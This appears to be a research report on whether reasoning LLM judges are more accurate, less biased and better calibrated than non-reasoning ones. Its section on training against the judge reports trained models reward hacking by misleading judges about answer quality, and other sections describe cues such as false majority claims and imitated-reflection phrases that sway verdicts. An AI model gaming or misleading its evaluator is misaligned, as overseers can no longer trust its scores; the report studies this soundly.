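Even with thinking on, the 0.6B model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety. Jayarao and colleagues reasonably conclude that a judge needs a minimum capacity. However, the model was probably guessing rather than preferring the worse answers. In thinking mode, it gave no readable verdict on 7.0% of hard-chat items and 4.3% of safety items. If those counted as errors, it was right on 50.1% and 50.3% of the items it did answer, which is about what guessing would produce.

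The published operation counts imply that even with thinking off, the 4B model's output was roughly a fifth to a third as long as the prompt, which is far longer than a verdict alone. Zhang and colleagues asked their non-thinking judges for a short explanation. Both studies therefore compare a long reasoning trace with a short explanation, not with an immediate verdict.

### Does thinking help because the judge solves the problem?

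Among other help, Jayarao and colleagues gave the non-thinking judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This roughly tests the idea that thinking helps judges by letting them solve the problem. If that were thinking's only benefit, the reference answer should close most of the gap with the thinking judge.

| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
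| No help | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Vote among repeated runs | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2 to 9.0 |
| Written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

The reference answer closed a little under half of the gap on reasoning and a little over half on hard chat. Its compute figure excludes the compute used to write the reference. Some of the remaining gap may come from more careful checking of the two answers, and some from references that are wrong or hard to use. For example, a correct program may look nothing like the reference program. The references closed less of the gap for the 1.7B model, 41% on reasoning and 22% on hard chat.

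Voting probably added so little because repeated runs of the same judge tend to make the same mistakes. Worked examples helped mainly on hard chat and safety, and they require a lot of extra computation because the model must process every example along with each new pair.

Safety is the exception to thinking's advantage. The 4B model scored 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking, against 87.7% with thinking, and the 1.7B model scored 84.5% against 71.7%. Worked examples also beat thinking at all three sizes. A judge can't work out by reasoning which policy the labels follow, just as a classifier can't deduce a dataset's conventions. Jayarao and colleagues say rubrics won at every scale, but the 0.6B model scored only 44.0% with one, lower than with no help.

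The rubrics may also have given the judge a hint about which behavior was correct. RewardBench divides its safety items into subsets, including one where the assistant should refuse and another where it should respond, and the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset. A judge of unsorted requests would not have any such hint. The published results include no run that combines a rubric with thinking, although that would be the natural choice for a safety judge.

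Thinking raised compute the most for the 0.6B model on reasoning items, to 4.3 times the baseline, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 2.9 times. On those items, the model wrote roughly 30 times as much with thinking on as with it off. The 4B model wrote about four to seven times as much, depending on the category.

### Which verdicts change

Jayarao and colleagues counted how often thinking corrected a pairwise verdict and how often it made a correct one wrong, a comparison not available for sentiment. On hard chat, thinking corrected the 4B model's verdict on 22.5% of items and made a correct verdict wrong on 4.0%. The figures were 16.6% and 1.7% on reasoning items, 6.2% and 2.7% on safety, and 2.7% and 1.8% on ordinary chat. Randomness between runs would not produce such lopsided counts on the harder categories. Over-deliberation does occur, but in these tests its harm was small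 compared with the benefit of thinking.

When a judge sees a pair in both orders and its verdict changes, it is right once and wrong once. Accuracy and consistency together therefore show how many pairs the judge got right both times, wrong both times, or right only once. The estimates below are approximate because Jayarao and colleagues measured consistency on a sample of 1,000 items.

| Qwen3-4B | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict depends on order |
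|---|---|---|---|
| Hard chat, thinking off | 46% | 26% | 27% |
| Hard chat, thinking on | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| Safety, thinking off | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| Safety, thinking on | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| Reasoning, thinking off | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| Reasoning, thinking on | 94% | 2% | 4% |

About half of the accuracy gain on reasoning items came from verdicts that stopped depending on the order of the answers. On hard chat, about four fifths of the gain came from pairs that the judge had previously got wrong in both orders. The hard-chat gain is more valuable because running each pair twice lets a user detect order-dependent verdicts, but not errors that the judge makes in both orders.

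Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often other irrelevant cues changed the 4B model's verdict. When another model padded the worse answer to make it longer, the verdict stayed the same 73.9% of the time with thinking off and 83.5% with thinking on. To test the "bandwagon" effect, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. Consistency was 86.6% without thinking and 91.8% with it. For answer order, average consistency over the four categories rose from 83.4% to 91.3% with thinking.

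Thinking lowered consistency in only three cases, each time by a small amount. When a sentence named the source of an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, thinking lowered consistency from 85.7% to 83.7% on hard chat and by 0.8 points on ordinary chat. When a sentence gave a demographic identity, thinking lowered it by 0.1 points on ordinary chat. Thinking did not lower consistency in any category under the order, length or bandwagon cues. Other studies have looked for biases that affect reasoning judges in particular.

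The benefit extends beyond English. On a 20% sample of M-RewardBench, which covers 23 language versions, thinking raised the 4B model's average score from 75.6% to 84.5%. Scores rose in every language, from 4.8 points in simplified Chinese to 13.1 in Persian. As in English, the gains came mainly from the reasoning (20.3 points) and hard chat (10.9) categories, while scores on ordinary chat did not improve.

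### Newer tests at one size

Two studies from 2026 support the main result and also test larger models. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Unlike the 2025 study, they used the same randomness setting for both modes. Thinking raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. Thinking also used 19 times as many tokens with the 1.7B model and about six times as many with the other two. Accuracy rose most on mathematics and code, while on safety and knowledge it rose little or fell.

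In one published example, a thinking judge failed on a factual question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. It settled on an answer that differed from the reference, then marked down the better response. Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations. A simpler explanation is that the judge did not know the fact and could not work it out by reasoning.

The same study also makes a comparison closer to this report's question, between Llama 3.1 8B and a version of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.1 8B judged 67.3% of pairs correctly, while the distilled version judged 79.9% correctly and used 4.1 times as many tokens. The 12.6-point gap is larger than any the study found by switching thinking on in Qwen3. The published table does not break these results down by subject, so mathematics and code may account for most of the gap.

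Using both models can be better than always using the reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to send each pair of answers to either the reasoning or the ordinary Llama model, which gave 80.9% accuracy with 2.9 times as many tokens as the ordinary model alone. Prompting the judge to decide when to reason did not work, because Qwen3 models with thinking off selected thinking for more than 99% of pairs.

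*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on general requests, most of which have no checkable answer. Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference verdicts on 79.8% of pairs without thinking and 85.0% with it. Training on similar verdicts raised these figures to 90.0% and 94.8% but did not close the gap.

The references came from gpt-oss-120b, itself a reasoning model, and the reasoning judge had learned from that model's traces. The test therefore shows that reasoning helps a small judge imitate a larger reasoning judge, which may not mean closer agreement with people. Liu and colleagues built these judges to supply rewards for training other models, and found that a judge's agreement score was a poor predictor of its usefulness for that purpose.

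Longer traces also improved agreement with the reference. When 8B judges were trained to score single answers, their chance-corrected agreement (where 100 is perfect) was 79.9 with traces averaging 43 tokens, 86.0 with 200 tokens and 89.3 with 982. A 14B judge trained to score without a trace reached 87.8, close to the best reasoning judge. Similarly, the 4B model without thinking matched the 1.7B model with thinking on RewardBench.

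### Training a model specifically to judge

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on judging answers rather than on mathematics and code. The model writes a reasoning trace, then scores both answers from 1 to 10. A program compares these scores with GPT-4's and adds up four rewards.

| Part of the reward | Points |
|---|---|
| Format | +1 if correct, −0.5 for scores outside the range, −1 for severe errors |
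| Which answer scores higher | +2 if it matches GPT-4, −1.5 if not |
| Closeness of the scores | +1 if identical, +0.6 if the winner is right and the scores differ by at most 2 in total |
| Gap between the scores | +0.2 if the winner is right and the gap is at least as wide as GPT-4's |

Suppose GPT-4 scored the two answers 8 and 4. A judge that writes 9 and 4 in the correct format earns 3.8 points, one that writes 7 and 4 earns 3.6, and one that writes 4 and 8 loses half a point. The bonus for a wide gap could be a drawback for users who need the scores as well as the verdict.

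The next table compares these judges with untrained models and with models trained on GPT-4's scores with ordinary fine-tuning. Agreement is the percentage of verdicts that match the reference.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with people | F1 against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 72.3 | 68.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 83.6 | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 83.7 | 77.7 | 72.1 |
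| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 76.9 | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 82.0 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 83.7 | 78.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 78.7 | 72.5 |

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning did about equally well on GPT-4's labels, the kind used in training. On human labels, reinforcement learning was ahead by 7.1 points at 3B and 4.7 at 7B, so its advantage was mostly in generalizing to a different set of labels. But the models differ in output order as well as training method, because the fine-tuned model gives its scores first and explains them afterwards. Testing a judge trained by reinforcement learning to give scores without a reasoning trace would show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning.

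The gains were larger where judging seemed to need more reasoning. Chen and colleagues used ratings of how much reasoning each verdict required to compare five categories of human-labelled items. In office software, where 7% of items needed reasoning, the 7B judge's F1 was the same as the fine-tuned model's. In entertainment and media, where 29% did, it was 4.5 points higher. The other three categories fell between these two, and their gains also rose with the share of items that needed reasoning. Five categories are weak evidence of a trend, however. More than 70% of items in every category did not need reasoning by this measure, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that judging is inherently reasoning-intensive.

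The abstract's claim that the 7B judge beats DeepSeek-R1 by 2.79% in F1 is also too strong. In the results table, the lead is 2.6 points, and DeepSeek-R1 has slightly higher agreement. Without the tied items, which are about a tenth of the set, their F1 scores are 83.5 and 83.4. With about 1,000 items, these results don't show that either model is better, but matching a far larger general reasoning model is still notable for a 7B judge.

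A small reward for reasoning traces longer than 120 tokens left agreement unchanged and lowered F1 by 3.7 points. Training made verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers, raising consistency from 77.1% to 84.5%, mainly because the judge favored the first answer less often (5.4% of cases, down from 13.0%). It favored the second answer about as often as before (10.1%, compared with 9.9%), so the imbalance became slightly larger and shifted toward the second answer.

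Order consistency can also be part of the reward, as in *J1* (2025), which trained judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters that outperformed judges distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Judges that reason only in text still struggle with some checks, particularly exact calculations. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trained a judge of 8 billion parameters to write code, run it and use the output in its reasoning. On one set of human preferences and checkable answers, this judge beat reasoning judges of 32 billion parameters.

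## Are reasoning judges harder to bias or to game?

A judge can do well on a benchmark and still be swayed by irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. Thinking raised a small Qwen3 judge's average consistency under such cues from about 85% to 91% in tests by Jayarao and colleagues, but results for larger models are more mixed. Misleading cues are also a milder test than using a judge's scores to train another model, because training gives that model thousands of chances to find what the judge wrongly rewards.

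### Majority opinions and false citations

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, and a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it is built on. They also tested GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, without a reasoning counterpart. The judges were tested on four sets of answer pairs with human preference labels, as well as ten-option exam questions in math, chemistry, history and psychology.

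The researchers ran each item with and without a cue. For the bandwagon cue, they falsely stated that most people had chosen a wrong answer. For the authority cue, they presented a wrong answer as backed by an expert. For the distraction cue, they added an irrelevant sentence about one of the answers, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". To test position bias, they moved the correct answer to the first or last place.

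The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same after a cue, averaged over the four datasets of each kind.

| Judge | Majority cue, preferences | Majority cue, facts | Authority cue, preferences | Authority cue, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67 | 81 | 91 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 77 | 88 | 90 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61 | 76 | 94 | 55 |
| Distilled R1 70B (reasoning) | 67 | 61 | 83 | 39 |
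| GPT-4o | 90 | 71 | 91 | 70 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions. These figures support that conclusion for DeepSeek-R1 but not for the distilled model, which changed its factual verdicts more often than Llama did.

Even R1's advantage against false citations appeared only in math and chemistry. The citations lowered V3's accuracy by 27 points in math and 31 in chemistry, but R1's by only 3 and 13. In history and psychology, the drops were nearly equal (18 and 12 points for V3, 17 and 12 for R1). This is probably because R1 can check a cited math answer by solving the problem, but cannot work out a historical fact that way. R1 had no such advantage against the majority cue in math, where its accuracy fell from 92% to 82% while V3's fell from 56% to 54%.

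The distilled model's factual results are too erratic to support a firm conclusion. Without any cue, it answered 71% to 75% of psychology questions correctly in three experiments but only 9% in the fourth, about the rate expected from guessing. The drop seems more likely to reflect a failure to read the model's answers than a real change in ability. In the majority test, each of the two reasoning models has identical figures for history and psychology, which suggests a copying error.

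On the preference datasets, the majority cue sharply reduced accuracy. In the worst case, R1 fell from 73% to 37%, V3 from 70% to 25% and Llama from 75% to 19%. The paper describes reasoning models as no more robust than ordinary ones here, but both reasoning models lost less accuracy on average than their non-reasoning counterparts: 21 points for R1 against 33 for V3, and 28 for the distilled model against 37 for Llama. GPT-4o lost only 7, so losses varied more between developers than between reasoning and non-reasoning models. It is also debatable whether following the majority is a mistake on these items, because a report that 90% of people prefer one answer is relevant evidence if a judge has to predict which answer people prefer, although here the report was false.

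Giving the models five worked examples of ignoring such cues helped more than reasoning did. On the one preference dataset where Wang and colleagues tried this, accuracy under the majority cue rose from 43% to 73% for V3 and from 50% to 75% for R1, and Llama reached 80%.

Reasoning helped more consistently against distraction. When the irrelevant sentence was about the better answer, V3 lost 30 and 20 points of accuracy on two of the preference datasets, while R1 lost 12 and 6. Llama lost 20 and 16, while the distilled model lost 4 and 1.

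### Later answers and phrases that imitate reflection

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the early judges it tested favored the first answer. Wang and colleagues report the opposite for reasoning models, which did better on preference pairs when the correct answer came last. R1 was right 70% of the time when the better answer came first and 81% when it came second. For V3, which has no reasoning training, the figures were 55% and 89%. The preference for later answers therefore seems to be a trait of DeepSeek's models rather than an effect of reasoning training, and it was about three times as strong in V3 as in R1. The distilled model, which was trained on R1's outputs, had a weaker preference (69% and 74%).

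Wang and colleagues suggest that these models treat later text as a conclusion because they were trained on many examples in which long reasoning leads to a final answer. To test this, the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek judges favored the second answer even more. They call this effect "superficial reflection bias" because the phrase only imitates deliberation.

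Reasoning models are not especially prone to this bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, repeated the test on 500 pairs with a wider range of judges. They put the better answer first and measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the phrase appeared. It was 11.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 8.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and 8.7% for Kimi-K2, a non-reasoning model. The most susceptible judge, at 33.7%, was Qwen2.5-7B, also a non-reasoning model.

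### Twelve biases compared

The reflection test is one of twelve in JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. For most of the others, a language model rewrote the answers to give the worse one superficial appeal, such as extra length or an invented citation, while trying to keep its quality the same. A second model then removed many of the pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better.

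The benchmark's score is the percentage of originally correct verdicts that a cue turns into wrong ones, so lower is better. The table compares two reasoning models with Kimi-K2 on six of the tests.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi-K2 (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 7.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 |
| Majority opinion | 15.1 | 8.8 | 22.6 |
| Imitated reflection | 11.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Longer answer | 22.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
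| Citation | 10.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Specific-looking details | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| All twelve tests | 11.8 | 12.3 | 12.4 |

The results for these three models do not support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that strong reasoning helps to reduce bias. The models' overall scores are almost the same, and without the order test, Kimi-K2 would have the lowest at 10.8%, against 12.3% for R1 and 12.7% for o4-mini. The reasoning judges were better at ignoring order and majority opinion but worse at ignoring length. The models also come from different makers, so the comparison cannot show whether reasoning reduces or increases bias.

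In a better-controlled experiment from the same study, Zhou and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5-7B as judges, first on a small set of example verdicts and then by reinforcement learning. When the first stage contained only labels, cues overturned 14.3% of the finished judge's correct verdicts. Adding reasoning traces lowered this to between 10.8% and 14.1%, depending on which model wrote them. The most effective traces came from GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, not from DeepSeek-R1. Including biased examples in the training data lowered the rate more than any of the traces did, from 20.7% to 10.8%.

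Benchmarks of this kind can also miss the opposite bias. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), a panel of recent judges had the most trouble with invented citations and emotional wording. When a citation changed a verdict, the change went against the answer containing it 89% of the time. JudgeBiasBench adds citations to the worse answer, so a judge that unfairly penalizes citations would appear robust. The same bias could explain an odd result from 2025, when attaching false authority to wrong answers in one preference dataset raised R1's accuracy from 68% to 81% and GPT-4o's from 66% to 80%.

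Larger judges may also gain less from thinking. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges that evaluate answers about images and found that thinking helped the smaller ones more. At around 30 billion parameters, it brought no significant gain for InternVL3.5 and slightly lowered Qwen3-VL's scores on open-ended answers. The paper suggests that thinking may amplify biases in larger judges, but its evidence for this is indirect because the scores measure how well judges follow stated criteria.

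### Training a model against the judge

Developers can use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program cannot check, such as writing a story, by having a judge score each attempt. The model being trained may learn to get high scores without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning judges prevent this. Their reference judge, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, produced about 164,000 training examples by scoring answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9.

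They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to write the score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned from the reference judge's traces as well as its scores. After this step, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because the model repeated itself or never stopped writing. Reinforcement learning reduced this to less than 1%. The reward for a valid score was 1 − d²/81, where d is the difference from the reference score and 81 is the largest possible d². Invalid scores earned −1.

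Finally, the researchers used each judge's scores as the reward for training three ordinary models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The training was similar to DeepSeek-R1's, except that the reward came from a judge instead of a program's check. The reference judge was not used for training, but it periodically scored the models' answers to 1,000 separate requests, so the researchers could see whether a rising reward reflected better answers by its standards.

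Models trained with any non-reasoning judge ended up with nearly perfect scores from that judge and poor ones from the reference judge. Making the judge larger only delayed the decline in reference scores. Models trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving under the reference judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to prevent a decline, but its models declined less severely than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

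A fixed test would not have predicted this. Before training, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's chance-corrected agreement with the reference judge on 738 answers. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but did far worse when used to provide rewards.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | What happened in training |
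|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no reference traces | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, short reference traces | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium reference traces | 86.0 | Less reward hacking, but scores below those with long traces |
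| 4B, reasoning, long reference traces | 85.9 | High scores from the reference judge |
| 8B, reasoning, long reference traces | 89.3 | High scores from the reference judge |

Three of the reasoning judges agreed with the reference to within a tenth of a point, yet training against them had three different results.

Liu and colleagues read over 100 answers from a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the model consistently got its high scores by misleading the reference judge about the quality of its answers. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to guard against this did not solve the problem. The answers also misled an ordinary judge, GPT-4.1. On a creative writing benchmark, it preferred them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model, a small model from 2024, above several leading models of 2025.

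### The reference judge is itself a reasoning model

The experiment may favor reasoning judges, because the small reasoning judges learned from the reference judge's traces and the same reference judge then decided which training had succeeded. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that using one family of judges for both reward and final evaluation makes a test circular. Liu and colleagues used different families, but the distillation created a similar link between reward and evaluation.

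Their own results largely support the objection. They trained two more reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the reference judge's reasoning traces. At 4 billion parameters, this lowered agreement on the fixed test only from 85.9 to 85.1. But the models trained against these judges hacked them much as others had hacked the non-reasoning judges. Reasoning before scoring was therefore not enough, since the judges that "succeeded" had also been trained on the reference judge's traces.

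One explanation is that the distilled judges picked up the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards. A model that learned to exploit a distilled judge would therefore also score higher with the reference judge. A non-reasoning judge probably has different weaknesses, so answers that exploit it get low scores from the reference judge. If so, both kinds of judge were gamed, but the reference judge's scores revealed it only for the non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Scores from people would help to settle it. The survey also suggests using a separate judge model, but that would have failed here if the model had been GPT-4.1.

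The experiment does show that reasoning judges can pass on a reference judge's preferences more faithfully than non-reasoning ones. This is useful if the reference judge is sound, but it takes a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues needed 32 processors to run the reasoning judge, as many as they used for the training itself.

### How much can a fixed test predict?

Agreement on a fixed test measures a judge's average performance on ordinary answers, but a model trained on the judge's scores moves toward unusual answers that the judge overrates. Two judges can have the same average agreement and very different worst cases. The worst case matters much more for rewards, public leaderboards and moderation, where people or models can keep trying until the judge errs in their favour, than for labelling an archive, where the texts are already written.

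When judges differ widely, a fixed test still has some value for predicting how much each will be exploited. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school math with judges that immediately answered "yes" or "no". Before training, each judge was scored on how often it rated a correct solution above a wrong one. Across 12 pairings of judge and model, judges with higher scores were exploited less (a rank correlation of −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The best judge scored 0.89 and by the end of training accepted 47% of one model's wrong answers, while a weaker judge from the same family scored 0.74 and accepted 99%. Liu and colleagues' judges were much closer together, which may be why the fixed test could not rank them.

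Reasoning does not reliably close the gap between a judge's accuracy on a fixed test and its accuracy during RL training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that judges with similar scores on a fixed test differed in accuracy during training. Reasoning made Qwen3 235B more accurate during training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

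How a judge uses its reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge shown a proposed answer without a reference answer tended to assess how plausible the proposal looked. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut its false positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. Stronger judges, groups of judges and prompts to recalculate did not eliminate the errors. A judge can use this safeguard only on questions whose answers it can work out, which are also the questions where R1 best resisted false citations. The safeguard offers little help with judging a story or deciding whether a post is hateful.

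## Why would a reasoning model need a different decision threshold?

An annotator that returns a score needs a decision threshold, which most software sets to 0.5 by default. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is probably not the best choice when one kind of error is worse than the other.

If the score is calibrated, the best threshold follows from those costs. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, explains calibration with a simple check: of all the items that score 0.7, about 70% should be positive. Let p be the calibrated probability that a post is hateful, c_false the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × c_false. Passing the post is a mistake with probability p, so the expected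 cost of passing is p × c_miss. The general rule, which Elkan (2001) sets out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the label with the lower expected cost. That means flagging the post when

(1 − p) × c_false < p × c_miss, which rearranges to p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss).

The threshold is 0.5 when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. It rises to 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 when a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and falls to 0.1 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

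The formula doesn't depend on the type of model, so two calibrated models should use the same threshold for the same job. A reasoning model needs a different threshold only if its scores correspond to different probabilities. Suppose only 70% of the posts it scores at 0.9 are hateful, and the share doesn't reach 90% until a score of 0.98. A user who wants to label posts hateful only when they are at least 90% likely to be should then set the threshold at 0.98.

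### One trace or the average of many

There is a specific reason to expect the scores to differ in meaning. A reasoning model first writes a trace z about the post x and only then gives a probability for the label y. Its full belief is an average over all the traces it might have written, weighted by how likely it was to write each one:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

A single run returns p(y|x, z) for one trace. Suppose 60% of the traces for a borderline post end with a score of 0.98 and 40% end with 0.02. The average is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.596, which is close to undecided, but any one run looks nearly certain.

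If a false alarm has a loss of 7 units and a miss has a loss of 3, the right threshold is 0.7. The average score of 0.596 is below that, so the post should pass, but a single run flags it 60% of the time. If the average is calibrated, passing the post has an expected loss of 0.596 × 3 = 1.79 units, and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.404 × 7 = 2.83. Relying on one run has an expected loss of 2.41 units, about a third more than always passing the post. Moving the threshold to 0.6 or 0.95 would not change how often a single run flags the post, because a single run never gives it a score between 0.02 and 0.98.

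The threshold also can't reliably separate this borderline post from an easy one whose traces all end at 0.98. Whenever the model writes a "hateful" trace for the borderline post, a single run gives both posts the same score. If the model always writes the same trace, the score becomes repeatable but no closer to the average across traces.

Averaging several runs helps, but a precise estimate takes many. Roitman treats the share of "yes" answers over repeated runs as an estimate of a model's implicit probability. In the worst case, it takes 97 runs to estimate that probability within 0.10 with 95% confidence, and 385 to estimate it within 0.05. Averaging the scores instead of counting the answers barely reduces the number of runs needed when the scores are this extreme. For the borderline post, the average of eight runs still has a standard error of 0.17 and lands above 0.7 about 32% of the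 time, compared with 60% for one run.

An extreme score is appropriate when a judge has correctly solved a math problem, since it should be nearly certain which answer is right. Extreme scores are a problem when the reasoning traces disagree because the item is ambiguous, or when they agree on something false. In the second case, averaging across traces doesn't help, because they share the same error.

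*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why reasoning models may be poorly calibrated. According to the paper, ordinary training to predict text produces calibrated answers when the model can estimate the distribution of its answers before writing its first word. That is harder when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Reinforcement learning can also break calibration because it optimizes a different objective. These predictions don't imply that calibration always fails.

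### Extreme scores, shifted scores and a new order

Reasoning can change scores in three ways, each needing a different remedy. It can push scores toward 0 and 1. It can raise or lower them all, so that more or fewer items pass the default threshold. It can also change the items' ranking.

The next table uses four invented posts to show each change separately. The right threshold for the original scores is 0.7. The "extreme" column cubes each post's odds, and the "shifted" column triples them. The last column swaps the scores of posts B and C.

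| Post | Original | Extreme | Shifted | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hateful) | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| B (hateful) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| C (harmless) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| D (harmless) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Flagged at 0.7 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C |
| Equivalent threshold | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.88 | None |

Extreme scores and shifted scores both cause a false alarm on post C at the old threshold. In both cases, raising the threshold restores all the original labels because the posts are still in the same order. If B and C swap places in that order, however, no threshold can flag B without also flagging C.

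The same is true of recalibration, which converts the scores instead of moving the threshold. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant, so it can correct the "extreme" column. Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it can correct the "shifted" column too. Neither method can correct the last column, because neither changes the order of the posts (unless the fitted slope is negative).

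A change in ranking can also be an improvement. If reasoning moves a sarcastic tweet above a sincere one that used to outrank it, the model now tells them apart better, and no adjustment to the direct scores could have done that. Qwen3-8B's gain on sarcasm could have come from a better ranking or only from shifted scores.

Moving the threshold can compensate for extreme scores only if the scores remain distinct. In the table, A and B still differ at 0.999 and 0.98. If both scores were more extreme and rounded to two decimals, they would both become 1.00, and any threshold would have to flag both or neither. If 290 posts out of 1,000 share the top score, a user who has time to review only 100 of them can't use the scores to choose which. More decimal places help only if the tiny differences reflect the posts and not the wording of the reasoning trace.

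### How prompted reasoning narrows the scores

The clearest measurements of narrowing come from ordinary models told to explain their grades before giving them. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters grade chatbot answers from 1 to 9, both with and without writing a brief explanation first. They recorded the probability each model gave to every possible grade, not only the grade it wrote.

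When GPT-4o graded RewardBench answers one at a time, the standard deviation of its grades fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it on a scale rescaled to 0–1, or from about 0.8 of a grade to 0.3 on the original scale. This measures how widely the model spread probability across grades for one answer, and so how much doubt remained in a single run, not how far apart it graded good and bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B's standard deviation fell less, from 0.101 to 0.060.

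The lost spread contained useful information. Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, and gives another an 8 with 60% and a 7 with 40%. Both get an 8 if the user takes the most likely grade, but their mean grades are 8.4 and 7.6. Without reasoning, taking the most likely grade produced ties on 17% of GPT-4o's RewardBench pairs and 35% of Llama's. On those tied pairs, the mean grade picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time.

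Direct grading beat grading after reasoning in 30 of 40 cases when the score was the mean grade, weighted by the judge's probabilities. The cases covered four models, five sets of answer pairs and two formats (grading the answers separately or together). For Llama on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely grade. Some of the apparent harm from reasoning therefore depends on whether the user scores answers with all the probabilities or only the most likely grade.

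Pairwise ranking, where the judge names the better answer, was the exception, as reasoning helped in most cases. It raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%, although GPT-4o did slightly better without it (90.5% against 88.6%). With reasoning, GPT-4o's spread in this format fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so its verdicts showed almost no uncertainty. Small Qwen3 judges also gained from thinking, so reasoning can improve a comparison even when the final score loses detail.

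### Fitted thresholds in two labelling studies

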